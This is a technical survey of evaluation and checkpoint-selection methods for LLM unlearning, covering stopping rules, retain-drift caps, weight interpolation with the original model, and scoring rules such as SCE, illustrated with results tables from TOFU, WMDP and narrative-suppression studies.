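An evaluation that accepts garbled answers also needs to check the replies for leaks, because a reply may give away the key fact before it breaks down. It needs a relearning test too, because gibberish can hide knowledge that is easy to restore. For example, a model unlearned with plain SimNPO recovered 53% of its lost answer probability within 32 steps of Tang and Khanna's attack.

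A model can apparently still pick the right letter on a multiple-choice question after it has lost the ability to write the answer, so claims that other behaviour is intact need evidence from written answers. Ling and colleagues tested models on MMLU questions with some content from the forgotten domain inserted. After GradDiff, multiple-choice accuracy was 47% for Zephyr-7B and 49% for Qwen3-8B, far above chance. But when the GradDiff model had to write out its answers to 500 such questions, they scored a ROUGE-L of 0.00 out of 100 against the correct answers, compared with 15.00 for the original model.

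The harmless prompts should include some that are close to the forgotten subject. Ling and colleagues asked which pigment makes plants green, and RMU's model correctly answered chlorophyll. After they added an introduction with terms such as "biosecurity", the same model replied "This is a saaaa". They measured the effect more broadly by putting a WMDP question in front of an ordinary MMLU question and scoring only the MMLU answer. These are the accuracies for Zephyr-7B, where RMU-LAT is a version of RMU with adversarial training:

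| Model | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6% | 57.5% | 24.5% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 42.2% |

The three unlearned models score almost the same on the usual benchmarks, WMDP and plain MMLU. The last column shows that RMU and RMU-LAT fall to about chance on harmless questions that follow a hazardous one. Even RA², which Ling and colleagues designed for this situation, loses about a quarter of the original accuracy. Putting a real WMDP question first is a severe test, and some developers may accept a model that breaks down after one. The chlorophyll prompt is harder to dismiss, because a biology student could easily write something like it.

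## Deciding when to stop, and moving a model back after overshooting

In ordinary training, researchers can stop when the loss on held-out examples starts to rise. An unlearning loss has no such turning point. Gradient ascent, for example, keeps lowering its loss long after the model has stopped working. Computing that loss on held-out paraphrases of the forget questions doesn't help, because general damage to the model lowers it there too. Stopping in time therefore requires other measurements. If a run has already gone too far, averaging its weights with the original model's can sometimes undo part of the damage.

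### Why the training loss doesn't show when to stop

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, compared training loss with model quality on TOFU's 10% forget set. They unlearned a one-billion-parameter Llama model with different random seeds and learning rates, then scored models between the original and the unlearned ones in weight space. As the models got further from the original, the training loss changed steadily in one direction, while quality improved and then got worse.

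They measured quality with a deviation score, which they took from earlier work on LUNAR, an unlearning method that steers the model's internal activations towards a state of not knowing:

$$\mathrm{DS} = 100\sqrt{F^2 + (1-R)^2}$$

Here $F$ is extraction strength on the forget set and $R$ is extraction strength on the retain set, though ROUGE-L can replace both. A lower deviation score is better, and 0 is ideal. A model scores 100 if it reproduces every answer in both sets or if it reproduces none. Like other one-sided scores, the deviation score improves when the model outputs gibberish on the forget set.

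*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024, a different paper from the one that defined the G-effect) reports results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 10% set. The original model had an extraction strength of 0.83 on both the forget and retain sets, which gives a deviation score of 85. After five epochs of GA, both values were 0.00 and the score was 100, which is worse than the original model's score. NPO ended at 0.16 on the forget set and 0.69 on the retain set, for a score of 35.

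Yang and colleagues' map shows models between the endpoints of runs, not the checkpoints that a run passes through. Wang and colleagues logged actual runs on the 5% set and found a similar mismatch for GA, whose loss kept falling after extraction strength on the forget set had quickly dropped to zero. The loss can therefore keep falling while training only damages the model. NPO's loss and extraction strength barely changed after the first epoch or so, because the weight it gives each example had fallen almost to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that this leaves unlearning incomplete, so a flat loss doesn't necessarily mean that forgetting is finished.

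*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) describes the lack of explicit stopping criteria as a general weakness of current unlearning objectives. It also argues that applying the same effort to every example unlearns some too aggressively and leaves others partly remembered, which no choice of stopping step can fully fix.

### Five stopping rules

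In this table, $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta_t$ is the model after $t$ steps.

| Rule | End the run when | Cost of one check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting threshold | $m_f(\theta_t) \le m_u(\theta_0)$ | A forward pass or short replies on forget examples | Gibberish satisfies it |
| Retain floor | $r(\theta_t) < \tau\, r(\theta_0)$ | The same, on retain examples | Depends heavily on the measure |
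| Cap on retain drift | $L_r(\theta_t) - L_r(\theta_0) > \epsilon$, or KL above a limit | One forward pass, no generated text | Misses damage confined to forget prompts |
| Cap on degraded outputs | $d(\theta_t) > d(\theta_0) + \delta$ | Generated replies plus a detector | Noisy on small samples |
| Fixed budget | $t = T$ | None | The right $T$ varies with the run |

**Forgetting threshold.** Unlearning can stop once $m_f$, which measures how well the model reproduces the forget set, falls to $m_u$, which measures how well the original model reproduces similar text it has never seen. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang et al., 2022) proposed an early rule of this kind for language models, counting a text as forgotten once the model's memorisation of it fell to the average for unseen text.

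*Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (Shi and Wang, 2026) uses a similar threshold for image classifiers. When accuracy on randomly chosen forget images falls to the original model's accuracy on validation images, the method sets the weight of the forget loss to zero and continues training on the retain data. Until then, the weight is 0.1 if retain accuracy has fallen more than forget accuracy, and 0.5 otherwise. The advantage over ending the run is that the remaining steps can repair damage.

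*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) combines a forgetting threshold with limits on which layers can change. After each round of unlearning, it checks a criterion such as word-for-word memorisation. If the model has not reached the threshold, the next round also trains the most relevant of the remaining layers.

An average over the forget set can hide examples that the model still remembers. Shi and Wang cite earlier evidence that the best stopping point differs between examples, and they derive a formula for how many separately trained models would give a 95% chance that at least one is optimal for every example. For 100 examples and ten epochs, the formula gives about $3\times10^{99}$. This greatly overstates the difficulty, because the formula amounts to assuming that each example's best epoch is random and independent of the others. Questions about the same author are probably forgotten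 at similar times, and a nearly optimal step is usually good enough. Even so, the share of examples still above the threshold is worth tracking alongside the average.

**Retain floor.** Wang and colleagues require a model to keep at least 90% of the original's retain extraction strength for Llama-2-7B, and 95% for the smaller Phi-1.5. They apply this floor after training. It would be very strict as a rule for ending a run. In the shortest NPO run reported in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, about a dozen steps cut retain extraction strength by about two fifths but barely changed model utility. A 90% floor on extraction strength would have ended that run almost immediately, while the same floor on model utility would have let it continue.

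**Cap on retain drift.** The loss on retain examples takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, so it can give early warning. A rise of $\epsilon$ in the loss per token multiplies perplexity by $e^{\epsilon}$. In Maharjan and Liu's GA run at $5\times10^{-6}$, the perplexities on the utility data correspond to a total rise in the loss of 0.23 after one epoch and 2.5 after two. A cap of 0.3 would have ended the run between the two checkpoints. The retain examples used for this check should be kept out of training, since a model can keep fitting its training examples while it gets worse on other text.

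**Cap on degraded outputs.** This is the only rule in the table that tests whether the model still writes usable text, but it is imprecise with small samples. If 10% of all replies are degraded, the share in a sample of 50 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A sample of 50 with no degraded replies is still compatible with a true share of up to 6%.

If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the right number depends on the method. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tests PMC, a method that trains the model on its own outputs, on Phi-1.5. The baselines converged after ten epochs, but PMC was still forgetting more at twenty, with little change in utility, so a ten-epoch budget would have stopped PMC too early.

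Yin and colleagues compared several of these controls for Margin Calibration, their extra training stage that lowers the probability of tokens that are still too likely after a finished run. They tried 20 and 40 steps instead of 80, a stronger KL penalty, and stopping once the margin on a held-out batch reached −2, −5 or −10. The stronger KL penalty helped most when the default settings had reduced utility. They conclude that a stopping rule has to cover privacy and general capability as well as the margin.

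### A monitoring loop

No single stopping rule covers both forgetting and damage, so a run needs at least one rule for each, plus a training budget. The loop below is for a TOFU run of about 125 steps. Its sample sizes and limits are reasonable starting points, but none of these papers tested the combination.

1. Before training, set aside 100 forget questions (ideally paraphrased), 100 retain examples that the run never trains on, and 50 ordinary prompts. Some of the ordinary prompts should be close to the forgotten subject. Score the original model on all of them. Also measure its extraction strength on 100 similar questions about authors it has never seen, which gives the forgetting target.

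2. Every five steps, save a checkpoint. Compute the loss on the held-out retain examples and extraction strength on the forget and retain examples.

3. Every ten steps, generate replies of up to 200 tokens to 50 of the forget questions and to the 50 ordinary prompts. Do this immediately if the retain loss has risen by more than 0.1 since the previous check. Run a repetition count and a gibberish classifier on the replies, and read a few of them.

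4. End the run for damage if the retain loss is more than 0.3 above its starting value. Also end it if more than five additional replies to the ordinary prompts are degraded, after confirming this on another 100 prompts. Apply the same limit to the forget questions unless garbled answers are acceptable there.

5. End the run for success if the model has met the forgetting target at two checks in a row without exceeding either limit, as long as the second check includes generated replies.

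6. Otherwise, end the run at step 125.

If damage to the model ends the run before it reaches the forgetting target, the learning rate or the loss weights probably need to change. If the run uses up its training budget without reaching the target, it needs more steps or a higher learning rate. Either way, choosing among the saved checkpoints is a separate decision.

### What frequent checking costs

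Yang and colleagues timed one training run, one evaluation on all their metrics and one evaluation of extraction strength alone. These are the times in minutes for TOFU's 10% set:

| Model | GradDiff run | NPO run | All metrics | Extraction strength only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.45 | 20.48 | 2.67 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.00 | 31.20 | 3.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.70 | 31.15 | 3.41 | 0.10 |
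| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.79 | 37.42 | 4.42 | 0.14 |

Checking every five steps means 25 checks per run. On the smallest model, measuring extraction strength 25 times takes 1.25 minutes, or 12% of the time a GradDiff run takes. Running 25 full evaluations would take 67 minutes, more than six times as long as the training. Even one full evaluation per epoch would take 27 minutes.

Extraction strength is quick to compute because it doesn't require generated text. One forward pass over the true answer finds the last position where the model's top prediction is wrong, and the model can complete the answer exactly only from a point after that. But without generated text, extraction strength can't detect degeneration, so the loop still needs some generated replies. Generating 100 short replies should take far less time than a full evaluation, though Yang and colleagues did not time that separately.

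### Mixing the original weights back in

If a run has overshot and no earlier checkpoint is good enough, the researcher can move the weights part of the way back:

$$\theta(a) = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta_u$$

Here $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model. Setting $a = 1$ leaves it unchanged, and $a = 0$ restores the original model. With LoRA, this means multiplying the adapter's contribution by $a$. The result differs from an earlier checkpoint because training doesn't follow a straight line through weight space.

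Wang and colleagues call this model mixing. They developed it to give different methods the same retention before comparing how much each one forgets. They look for the largest $a$ that satisfies the retain floor, and find it by binary search:

1. Start with the range from 0 to 1 and try the middle, $a = 0.5$.
2. If the mixed model keeps enough of its retain extraction strength, continue in the upper half of the range. If it doesn't, continue in the lower half.
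3. Repeat until the range is narrow enough.

This works because extraction strength changed smoothly and almost always in one direction as $a$ varied, for two models and four unlearning methods. However, the published procedure returns the last value of $a$ it tried, even if that value failed the test. This may be why several of the mixed Llama-2-7B models have a retain extraction strength of 0.70 to 0.72, below the floor of about 0.745. Returning the largest value that passed avoids the problem.

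The results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 5% set show what mixing recovers. The KL method is gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain data.

| Method | Retain, before mixing | Forget, before mixing | Retain, after mixing | Forget, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.77 | – | – |
| GA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| KL | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
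| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |

Mixing restored GA's performance on the retain set, but it also brought back 91% of the extraction strength on the forget set. On a paraphrased version of the forget data, the mixed GA model scored 0.48, compared with 0.41 before unlearning. Mixing also improved NPO's retention a lot, but brought back almost no forgotten content. GA's result was less extreme on the other forget sets, at 0.13 for the 1% set and 0.49 for the 10% set, so the result on the 5% set is worse than typical.

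Stopping earlier can make the repair more effective. Wang and colleagues trained with the KL method for one to five epochs and applied mixing each time. On the 5% set, the best number of epochs gave a forget extraction of 0.02 after mixing instead of 0.10, and a retain extraction of 0.79 instead of 0.72. On the 10% set, forget extraction was 0.22 instead of 0.28, with almost the same retain extraction. On the 1% set, the shorter run restored retain extraction to its original level, but forget extraction was higher (0.10 instead of 0.05).

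### The two procedures in UnlearningSoup

Yang and colleagues turn mixing into a replacement for part of the hyperparameter search. Their first procedure, EfficientSoup, needs only two unlearning runs, which by default differ only in random seed:

1. Compute the deviation score of both unlearned models, and call the better one $\theta_1$ and the other $\theta_2$.
2. Search between the original model and $\theta_1$ by repeatedly narrowing the range of mixtures, and keep the best model found so far.
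3. Search in the same way between that best model and $\theta_2$.

The result is a weighted average of the original model and the two unlearned models. Wang and colleagues' search constrains only retention, whereas the deviation score also gets worse when forgotten content returns.

The search has to be reasonably fine. For GradDiff on the three-billion-parameter Llama model, the deviation score was 46 at a search depth of two, 29 at three and 25 at four. Starting from two learning rates or two loss weights instead of two seeds changed the score only slightly, to 28 and 25 respectively.

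The second procedure, PerformanceSoup, is for a researcher who has already trained several candidates:

1. Convert each model's deviation score into a performance score, $P = 1 - \mathrm{DS}/100$, and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Start with the best model and add the next one, weighting each by its share of the total $P$. Two models with deviation scores of 40 and 60 would get weights of 0.6 and 0.4.
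3. Evaluate the mixture, and drop the new model if it made the score worse.
4. Continue down the list.

Weighted mixing did somewhat better than equal weights. For GradDiff on Qwen2.5-7B, the best single model had a deviation score of 80. Averaging all seven candidates equally left it at 80, equal weights with the test in step 3 lowered it to 47, and PerformanceSoup lowered it to 43.

The paper claims that EfficientSoup makes hyperparameter selection 2.4 to 3.3 times faster. The baseline on TOFU is a search of seven runs. For GradDiff on Llama-3.2-1B, the seven runs and their evaluations take 76 minutes, while EfficientSoup takes 24. A search of only three runs would take about 34 minutes, so EfficientSoup would be 1.4 times faster. PerformanceSoup saves no training because it uses all seven runs, and it increases the total time on TOFU by up to 1.8%.

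EfficientSoup improved the overall quality score for every method and model that Yang and colleagues tested on TOFU. The separate forgetting and retention scores are more informative than the overall score, which is their root mean square, because a high score on one can make up for a very low score on the other. For example, a model with 8 out of 10 for forgetting and 0 for retention would get 5.7 overall, above the original one-billion-parameter model's 5.2.

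### Whether the repaired model writes usable text

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the replies to forget questions from 0 to 10. The grade is the harmonic mean of four criteria: fluency, relevance, absence of made-up information, and difference from the true answer. Refusals score higher on relevance, so a fluent wrong answer gets a mediocre grade. A grade close to zero means the replies failed badly on at least one criterion, though not necessarily on fluency.

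For PerformanceSoup, the detailed results make it possible to compare retention with the forget replies:

| Run | Retain extraction | Forget ROUGE-L | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, Qwen2.5-7B, 10% set | 0.20 → 0.57 | 0.009 → 0.008 | 0.03 → 0.36 |
| GradDiff, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 5% set | 0.35 → 0.61 | 0.000 → 0.003 | 0.01 → 0.08 |
| NPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 5% set | 0.34 → 0.69 | 0.40 → 0.12 | 5.40 → 5.93 |

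In both GradDiff runs, the repair greatly improved retention and raised the aggregate score, but the replies to forget prompts still shared almost no words with the true answers and still got grades close to zero. Normal wrong answers on TOFU share many words with the right ones, so these replies are probably still degenerate. PerformanceSoup never mixes in the original model, which may limit how much text quality it can restore.

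EfficientSoup does include the original model, and its results are better but uneven. On the 10% set, it raised the grades of six GradDiff models from between 0.03 and 0.39 out of 10 to between 0.46 and 2.15. The paper reports one of these gains, from 0.05 to 2.15, as 4,326%. The largest absolute gains came from the eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the 5% set, where NPO rose from 1.0 to 4.3 and SimNPO from 0.2 to 3.1, though GradDiff fell from 0.14 to 0.09. Grades changed little for methods whose models already wrote good replies, such as LUNAR.

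Yang and colleagues' own analysis suggests why badly damaged models benefit less. They assume that half the squared deviation score, $J$, follows a parabola along the line between the original and the unlearned model. If the best mixture lies between the two, its remaining error is

$$J(\theta(\hat a)) - J^{*} = (1-\cos^2\phi)\,\big(J(\theta_0) - J^{*}\big)$$

where $J^{*}$ is the lowest achievable value and $\phi$ is the angle between the actual weight change and the ideal one, in a geometry that gives more weight to directions that affect the score. With a cosine of 0.9, mixing can remove 81% of the original model's excess error. With a cosine of 0.1, it can remove only 1%. In a collapsed model most of the weight change is damage, so the cosine is small, and moving back removes the forgetting along with the damage. The authors also warn that the parabola is a poor approximation for collapsed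 models.

According to the same analysis, good models from different runs lie in one broad region of weight space, because the score is nearly flat in all but two directions. This flatness concerns only the two extraction strengths, so moving the weights in a direction that leaves both unchanged could still ruin the generated text.

### Whether the forgotten content returns

When asked directly, the EfficientSoup models reproduced little of the forget set, as expected from a search that penalises it. Relearning gives a less favourable picture. Yang and colleagues trained unlearned versions of the three-billion-parameter Llama model on the forget set for one epoch. They included WGA, a version of gradient ascent that pushes less on tokens that are already unlikely. These are the extraction strengths on the forget set, where lower is better:

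| Method | Best single model | After relearning | EfficientSoup | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| WGA | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| LUNAR | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The WGA mixture looked better than the best single model before relearning but worse afterwards. Yang and colleagues describe the overall robustness as comparable, and a combined score over four forgetting measures supports this for WGA. But low extraction strength after mixing evidently doesn't show that the knowledge is harder to recover, so a repaired model needs its own relearning test.

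Shi and Wang replace the straight line with a curve:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_0 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_c + t^2\,\theta_u$$

The control model $\theta_c$ is trained so that models along the curve keep what they learned from the retain data and lose what they learned from the forget data. This can reach models that linear interpolation can't, but it requires another stage of training. The experiments used image classifiers, so they don't test whether the method restores fluent text.

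For a language model, a short test can show whether straight mixing is worth pursuing. The first step is to find the largest $a$ that satisfies the retain floor and check whether the model meets the forgetting target at that value. If it doesn't, a smaller $a$ is unlikely to help, because it would normally bring back even more of the forgotten content. The remaining options are to mix from an earlier checkpoint or to train again with gentler settings. If the model does meet the target, the next step is to generate replies to the forget questions before accepting it. If the replies are degraded, smaller values of $a$ are worth trying as long as the model still meets the forgetting target.

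## Choosing among saved checkpoints

A run that saves a checkpoint every ten steps can produce dozens of them. Researchers usually choose among them with a selection rule, a fixed criterion for ranking checkpoints or ruling some out. Papers tend to state the rule in a sentence or two, but it can matter as much as the loss function. In the invented run with 100 forget prompts, the share of degraded replies ranges from 6% to 75%, depending on the rule used to choose the checkpoint.

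### A floor on utility

Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, introduce ReGLU, a way of training low-rank adapters that keeps their output away from the main directions of the retain set's representations. To compare it with other methods, they searched the hyperparameters of each one, discarded every checkpoint below 95% of the original model's utility, and kept the one that forgot most:

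$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta_t}\;F(\theta_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(\theta_t)\ge 0.95\,U(\theta_0)$$

On TOFU, $F$ is forget quality and $U$ is model utility. On WMDP, $F$ is accuracy on the hazardous questions, where lower is better, and $U$ is MMLU accuracy. The floor on $U$ gives all methods similar utility, so Xiao and colleagues can compare them on forgetting alone.

The rule can miss damage that its utility score doesn't measure. Zephyr-7B starts at about 58% on MMLU, which puts the floor at about 55%. The RMU model that Ling and colleagues tested scored 56.5% and would pass, even though its accuracy dropped to chance on harmless questions that followed a hazardous one. An MMLU floor also doesn't test written answers.

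Utility above the floor doesn't affect the choice, so the rule tends to favour checkpoints just above it. The original model always passes, so if a method damages the model early, the only checkpoints that pass may be ones that have barely changed. In Xiao and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 1% forget set, the original model had a log-scaled forget quality of −2.9 and the best permitted GradDiff checkpoint had −3.3. Higher is better, so keeping the original would have been the better choice by their own measure. Adding step 0, the original model, to the candidates makes such failures obvious.

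A floor can also apply to text quality itself. In *LLM Unbranding*, Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues (2026) tried to stop four models from naming or alluding to particular brands, and had a judge model grade replies for coherence and usability on a five-point scale. A floor on this grade has to account for the original model's grade. The original models' averages ranged from 4.54 to 4.85, so a floor of 4.5 would allow Mistral-7B almost no decline but let Qwen3-8B lose 0.35. An average can also hide failures. If nine tenths of the replies get 4.9 and the rest are gibberish graded 1, the average is still 4.51. A limit on the share of bad replies avoids this, and it needs to apply separately to replies to forget prompts.

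### Combined scores

A combined score lets a gain in forgetting make up for a loss of utility. Dorna and colleagues gave each unlearning method 27 tuning trials and used a harmonic mean (HM) to choose among them:

$$S=\mathrm{HM}(M,U),\qquad U=\mathrm{HM}(\text{model utility},\ \text{fluency})$$

$$M=\mathrm{HM}(1-\text{ES},\ 1-\text{EM},\ 1-\text{PP},\ 1-\text{TR})$$

$M$ rises as the model forgets. ES is extraction strength, EM is the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding tokens, PP is the probability of a paraphrased answer, and TR is the paper's version of the truth ratio. Both parts of $U$ are relative to the original model.

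Fluency is the gibberish classifier's score on forget-related prompts, so the rule counts degraded forget answers. But they have a limited effect on $S$, because fluency is only half of $U$ and $U$ is only half of $S$. The GradDiff model in the comparison had a $U$ of 0.79. If its model utility was intact, its fluency could have been as low as 65% of the original model's.

The bigger weakness is that $M$ rewards forgetting without limit. GradDiff got the highest $S$ of all eight methods, 0.87, with an $M$ of 0.97. A model retrained without the forget set has an $S$ of only about 0.47, because its $M$ is 0.31 even though its $U$ is 0.99. (The published table gives an $S$ of 0.58, which is close to the value with a privacy score included.) The rule therefore ranks the ideal model well below an over-unlearned one. GradDiff's privacy score, which measures how closely its membership-inference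 results match the retrained model's, was only 0.003 and would have revealed the problem. Dorna and colleagues left this score out of tuning because it requires a retrained model.

Ożóg and colleagues use a simpler harmonic mean for their own method, MUTE, which leaves the weights alone and searches for a system prompt that suppresses a brand. If $L$ is the share of forget replies that reveal the brand and $R$ is the share of retain questions answered correctly, a prompt scores

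$$\frac{2(1-L)R}{(1-L)+R}$$

This formula has no term for text quality, which is a fairly small risk when the weights stay frozen but a much larger one if someone uses the formula to choose unlearning checkpoints.

They also tested how much the formula matters, using five brands, four models and three search seeds. The average quality grade was 4.44 with the harmonic mean, 4.45 with an arithmetic mean and 4.38 when the search considered leakage alone. Searching on leakage alone didn't even reliably reduce leakage. On new questions, it raised brand mentions from 7.0% to 9.1% for Qwen3-8B and lowered them from 6.0% to 5.2% for Qwen3-14B. Retain accuracy was close to 100% throughout, so this was an easy test for all three formulas.

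The deviation score used for model mixing is another combined score with no measure of fluency.

### Matching the loss on unseen text

*H2DF* (Yao, 2026) chooses the checkpoint whose losses on the forget set are most similar to losses on text the model has never seen. The training objective has a similar aim. Before training, the method sets a lower target $a_i$ and an upper target $b_i$ for each forget example, based on the original model's losses on similar unseen texts. Training raises the example's loss until it passes $a_i$, and an optional second term lowers the loss if it exceeds $b_i$.

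In the experiments on MUSE's news articles, $a_i$ is the median loss for similar unseen texts and $b_i$ is the 90th percentile. If the model had never seen the forget examples, about half of them should fall below their lower targets. The rule therefore picks the step

$$\hat t=\arg\min_t\;\big|\,p_t-0.5\,\big|$$

where $p_t$ is the share of 200 validation examples still below target. This is a two-sided score that doesn't require a retrained model.

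However, the rule uses only the share of examples below the band. For unseen text, about 50% of examples should be below the band, 40% inside it and 10% above it. At step 40, Yao's two-sided objective left 57.5% below, 12.5% inside and 30% above. A version without the upper term left 43.5% below, 9.5% inside and 47% above. By this rule, the second version would be slightly better because 43.5% is closer to 50%, even though nearly half its examples have overshot the band and its loss on retain text is higher (1.79 compared with 1.60). With 200 examples, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is far too large to distinguish between distances of 6.5 and 7.5 points from 50%.

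A checkpoint can also satisfy the rule because the model is damaged in general. On the full test sets, the chosen model's loss per token had risen by 0.98 on forget text and 0.91 on retain text. An attacker could still use the loss to tell forget examples from unseen ones almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.95 instead of 0.98 (0.5 is chance). The loss on unseen text had probably risen too, but the targets were still the ones computed from the original model.

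The result also varied with the random seed. Training ran for 50 steps, and the rule chose steps 40, 50 and 50 for the three seeds. With the second seed, 93% of the examples were still below target at the chosen step, so even the best available checkpoint had unlearned almost nothing. The rule needs a maximum distance from one half, and the researcher should reject the whole run if no checkpoint falls within it.

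### The LENS study

Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, treat unlearning as a problem of choosing a point on the training trajectory. They tried to stop four multilingual models of roughly 12 billion parameters (Lapa, Gemma, Qwen and TAIDE-Gemma) from endorsing two contested political narratives, one that NATO expansion forced Russia into war against Ukraine, and the other that the United States exploits Taiwan and may abandon it. Their evaluation protocol, LENS (Level-based Evaluation of Narrative Suppression), includes direct prompts that ask for an explanation of the narrative, attributed prompts that present it as other people's claim, and contrastive prompts that set it beside a competing explanation.

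For each combination of model, language and narrative, an annotator picked the forget set from the original model's answers to direct prompts, choosing those that endorsed the narrative. Makovska and Fletcher trained LoRA adapters at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with four methods: GA, GradDiff, NPO with a KL penalty, and GA-Retain, which adds terms to GA that preserve normal behaviour. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, up to step 260. With 13 model-language pairs, this came to 104 runs and up to about 2,700 checkpoints.

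Every checkpoint first answered 15 prompts, five of each kind. A classifier labelled the replies that endorsed the narrative, and automatic checks flagged those that were empty, repetitive or broken. Makovska and Fletcher ranked the checkpoints by score, reviewed the candidates' replies and made the final choice. Only the chosen checkpoint then answered all 150 prompts. This takes about 55,000 replies in total, whereas testing every checkpoint on all 150 would take about 400,000.

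They call their ranking score Suppression–Collapse Efficiency, or SCE:

$$s=\frac{\max(B-A,\,0)}{\max(B,\,1)},\qquad g=\frac{D}{N},\qquad \text{SCE}=s\,(1-g)^2$$

Out of $N$ replies, $B$ endorsed the narrative before unlearning. After unlearning, $A$ are usable but still endorse it, and $D$ are degraded. Suppression is $s$, and the degraded share is $g$.

The penalty is necessary because a degraded reply no longer counts in $A$, so breaking replies also raises $s$. A run that forgets nothing but breaks a random fraction $g$ of its replies has suppression $s=g$ and a score of $g(1-g)^2$, which is at most about 0.15. Without the square, the same run could score up to 0.25, and with a harmonic mean of $s$ and $1-g$ it could score up to 0.5.

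Makovska and Fletcher found that the useful checkpoints lie in the middle of a run. Early ones mostly left the narrative intact, while late ones often suppressed it by producing repetitive, broken or empty replies. Across the eight combinations of method and narrative, the median chosen step was between 150 and 180. Individual choices ranged from step 10 to step 260, so each run still needs to be searched.

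A run whose best checkpoint is at either end of that range needs checking. For TAIDE-Gemma and the NATO narrative in English, NPO's best checkpoint was at step 10 and had an SCE of only 0.08, so unlearning never worked in that run. A best checkpoint at step 260 may mean that training ended too soon. For TAIDE-Gemma and the Taiwan narrative in Simplified Chinese, GA's best checkpoint was at step 260, when the score was still improving, half of the endorsements were gone and no replies were degraded.

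These are the pooled results for chosen checkpoints, by type of prompt:

| Narrative | Prompt | Suppression | Degraded share | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | Direct | 0.743 | 13.6% | 0.555 |
| NATO | Attributed | 0.664 | 12.4% | 0.510 |
| NATO | Contrastive | 0.698 | 8.1% | 0.589 |
| Taiwan | Direct | 0.773 | 3.5% | 0.720 |
| Taiwan | Attributed | 0.681 | 1.5% | 0.661 |
| Taiwan | Contrastive | 0.581 | 2.0% | 0.558 |

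For both narratives, the share of degraded replies was highest on direct prompts, the kind used to produce the forget set. Even after a search designed to avoid collapse, about one in seven replies to direct prompts about NATO was unusable. Suppression carried over to the other prompts, but less completely.

### What a high SCE can hide

SCE uses only replies to prompts about the target, so it doesn't measure damage elsewhere. These are the four highest-scoring English checkpoints in Makovska and Fletcher's check for wider damage. The perplexity before unlearning is calculated from the reported change in loss.

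| Model and narrative | Method, step | SCE | Change in MMLU accuracy | Retain perplexity | KL on retain contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIDE-Gemma, Taiwan | GA, 250 | 1.000 | −0.013 | 1.9 → 220 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, Taiwan | GradDiff, 220 | 0.982 | −0.010 | 1.5 → 1.7 | 0.16 |
| Lapa, NATO | GA-Retain, 130 | 0.929 | −0.020 | 1.4 → 153 | 1.49 |
| Qwen, NATO | GradDiff, 250 | 0.871 | −0.007 | 1.3 → 1.4 | 0.18 |

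TAIDE-Gemma's checkpoint has a perfect score. None of its 150 replies endorsed the narrative, compared with 61 before unlearning, and none counted as degraded. Accuracy on a small MMLU subset fell by only 1.3 percentage points, but perplexity on the retain answers rose more than a hundredfold. Adding a cap on retain drift to SCE would have ruled out this checkpoint, whereas adding an MMLU floor would not.

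Checkpoint choice also depends on how drift is measured. Gemma's chosen NATO checkpoint had a KL divergence of 0.55, close to TAIDE-Gemma's 0.59, but a retain perplexity of only 5.1. A cap on perplexity would therefore separate the two models much more clearly than a cap on KL.

A model with high retain perplexity can still write fluently, as TAIDE-Gemma's sample replies show, but those replies don't always answer the question. When asked to summarise the argument that the United States uses Taiwan for its own interests, the model instead described Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American arms sales. An accurate summary would have been useful, but SCE gives full credit to a reply that changes the subject, as long as the checks don't flag it.

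The checks also miss some poor writing. None of the 150 replies from Gemma's NATO checkpoint counted as degraded, but its reply to a question about why NATO expansion had forced Russia into conflict with Ukraine was "Russia said they were, but Ukraine wasn't joining, nor planned to." Few readers would call this a usable answer, even though it isn't a repetition loop or a string of stray characters.

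### The rules on one trajectory

The invented run allows a direct comparison of these rules, with its forget score as $s$ and the share of replies that are not degraded as fluency. The comparison leaves out H2DF's rule, which requires the loss on each example, and Maharjan and Liu's limit of 100, which requires perplexities, because the run includes neither.

| Rule | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 | Step 250 | Choice |
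|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 0.245 | 0.619 | 0.441 | 0.062 | 0.000 | 100 |
| Harmonic mean of forget score and off-target utility | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 200 |
| The same, with fluency as half of utility | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 150 |
| 95% utility floor, then forget score | 0.25 | 0.70 | – | – | – | 100 |
| 90% utility floor, then forget score | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 | – | 200 |
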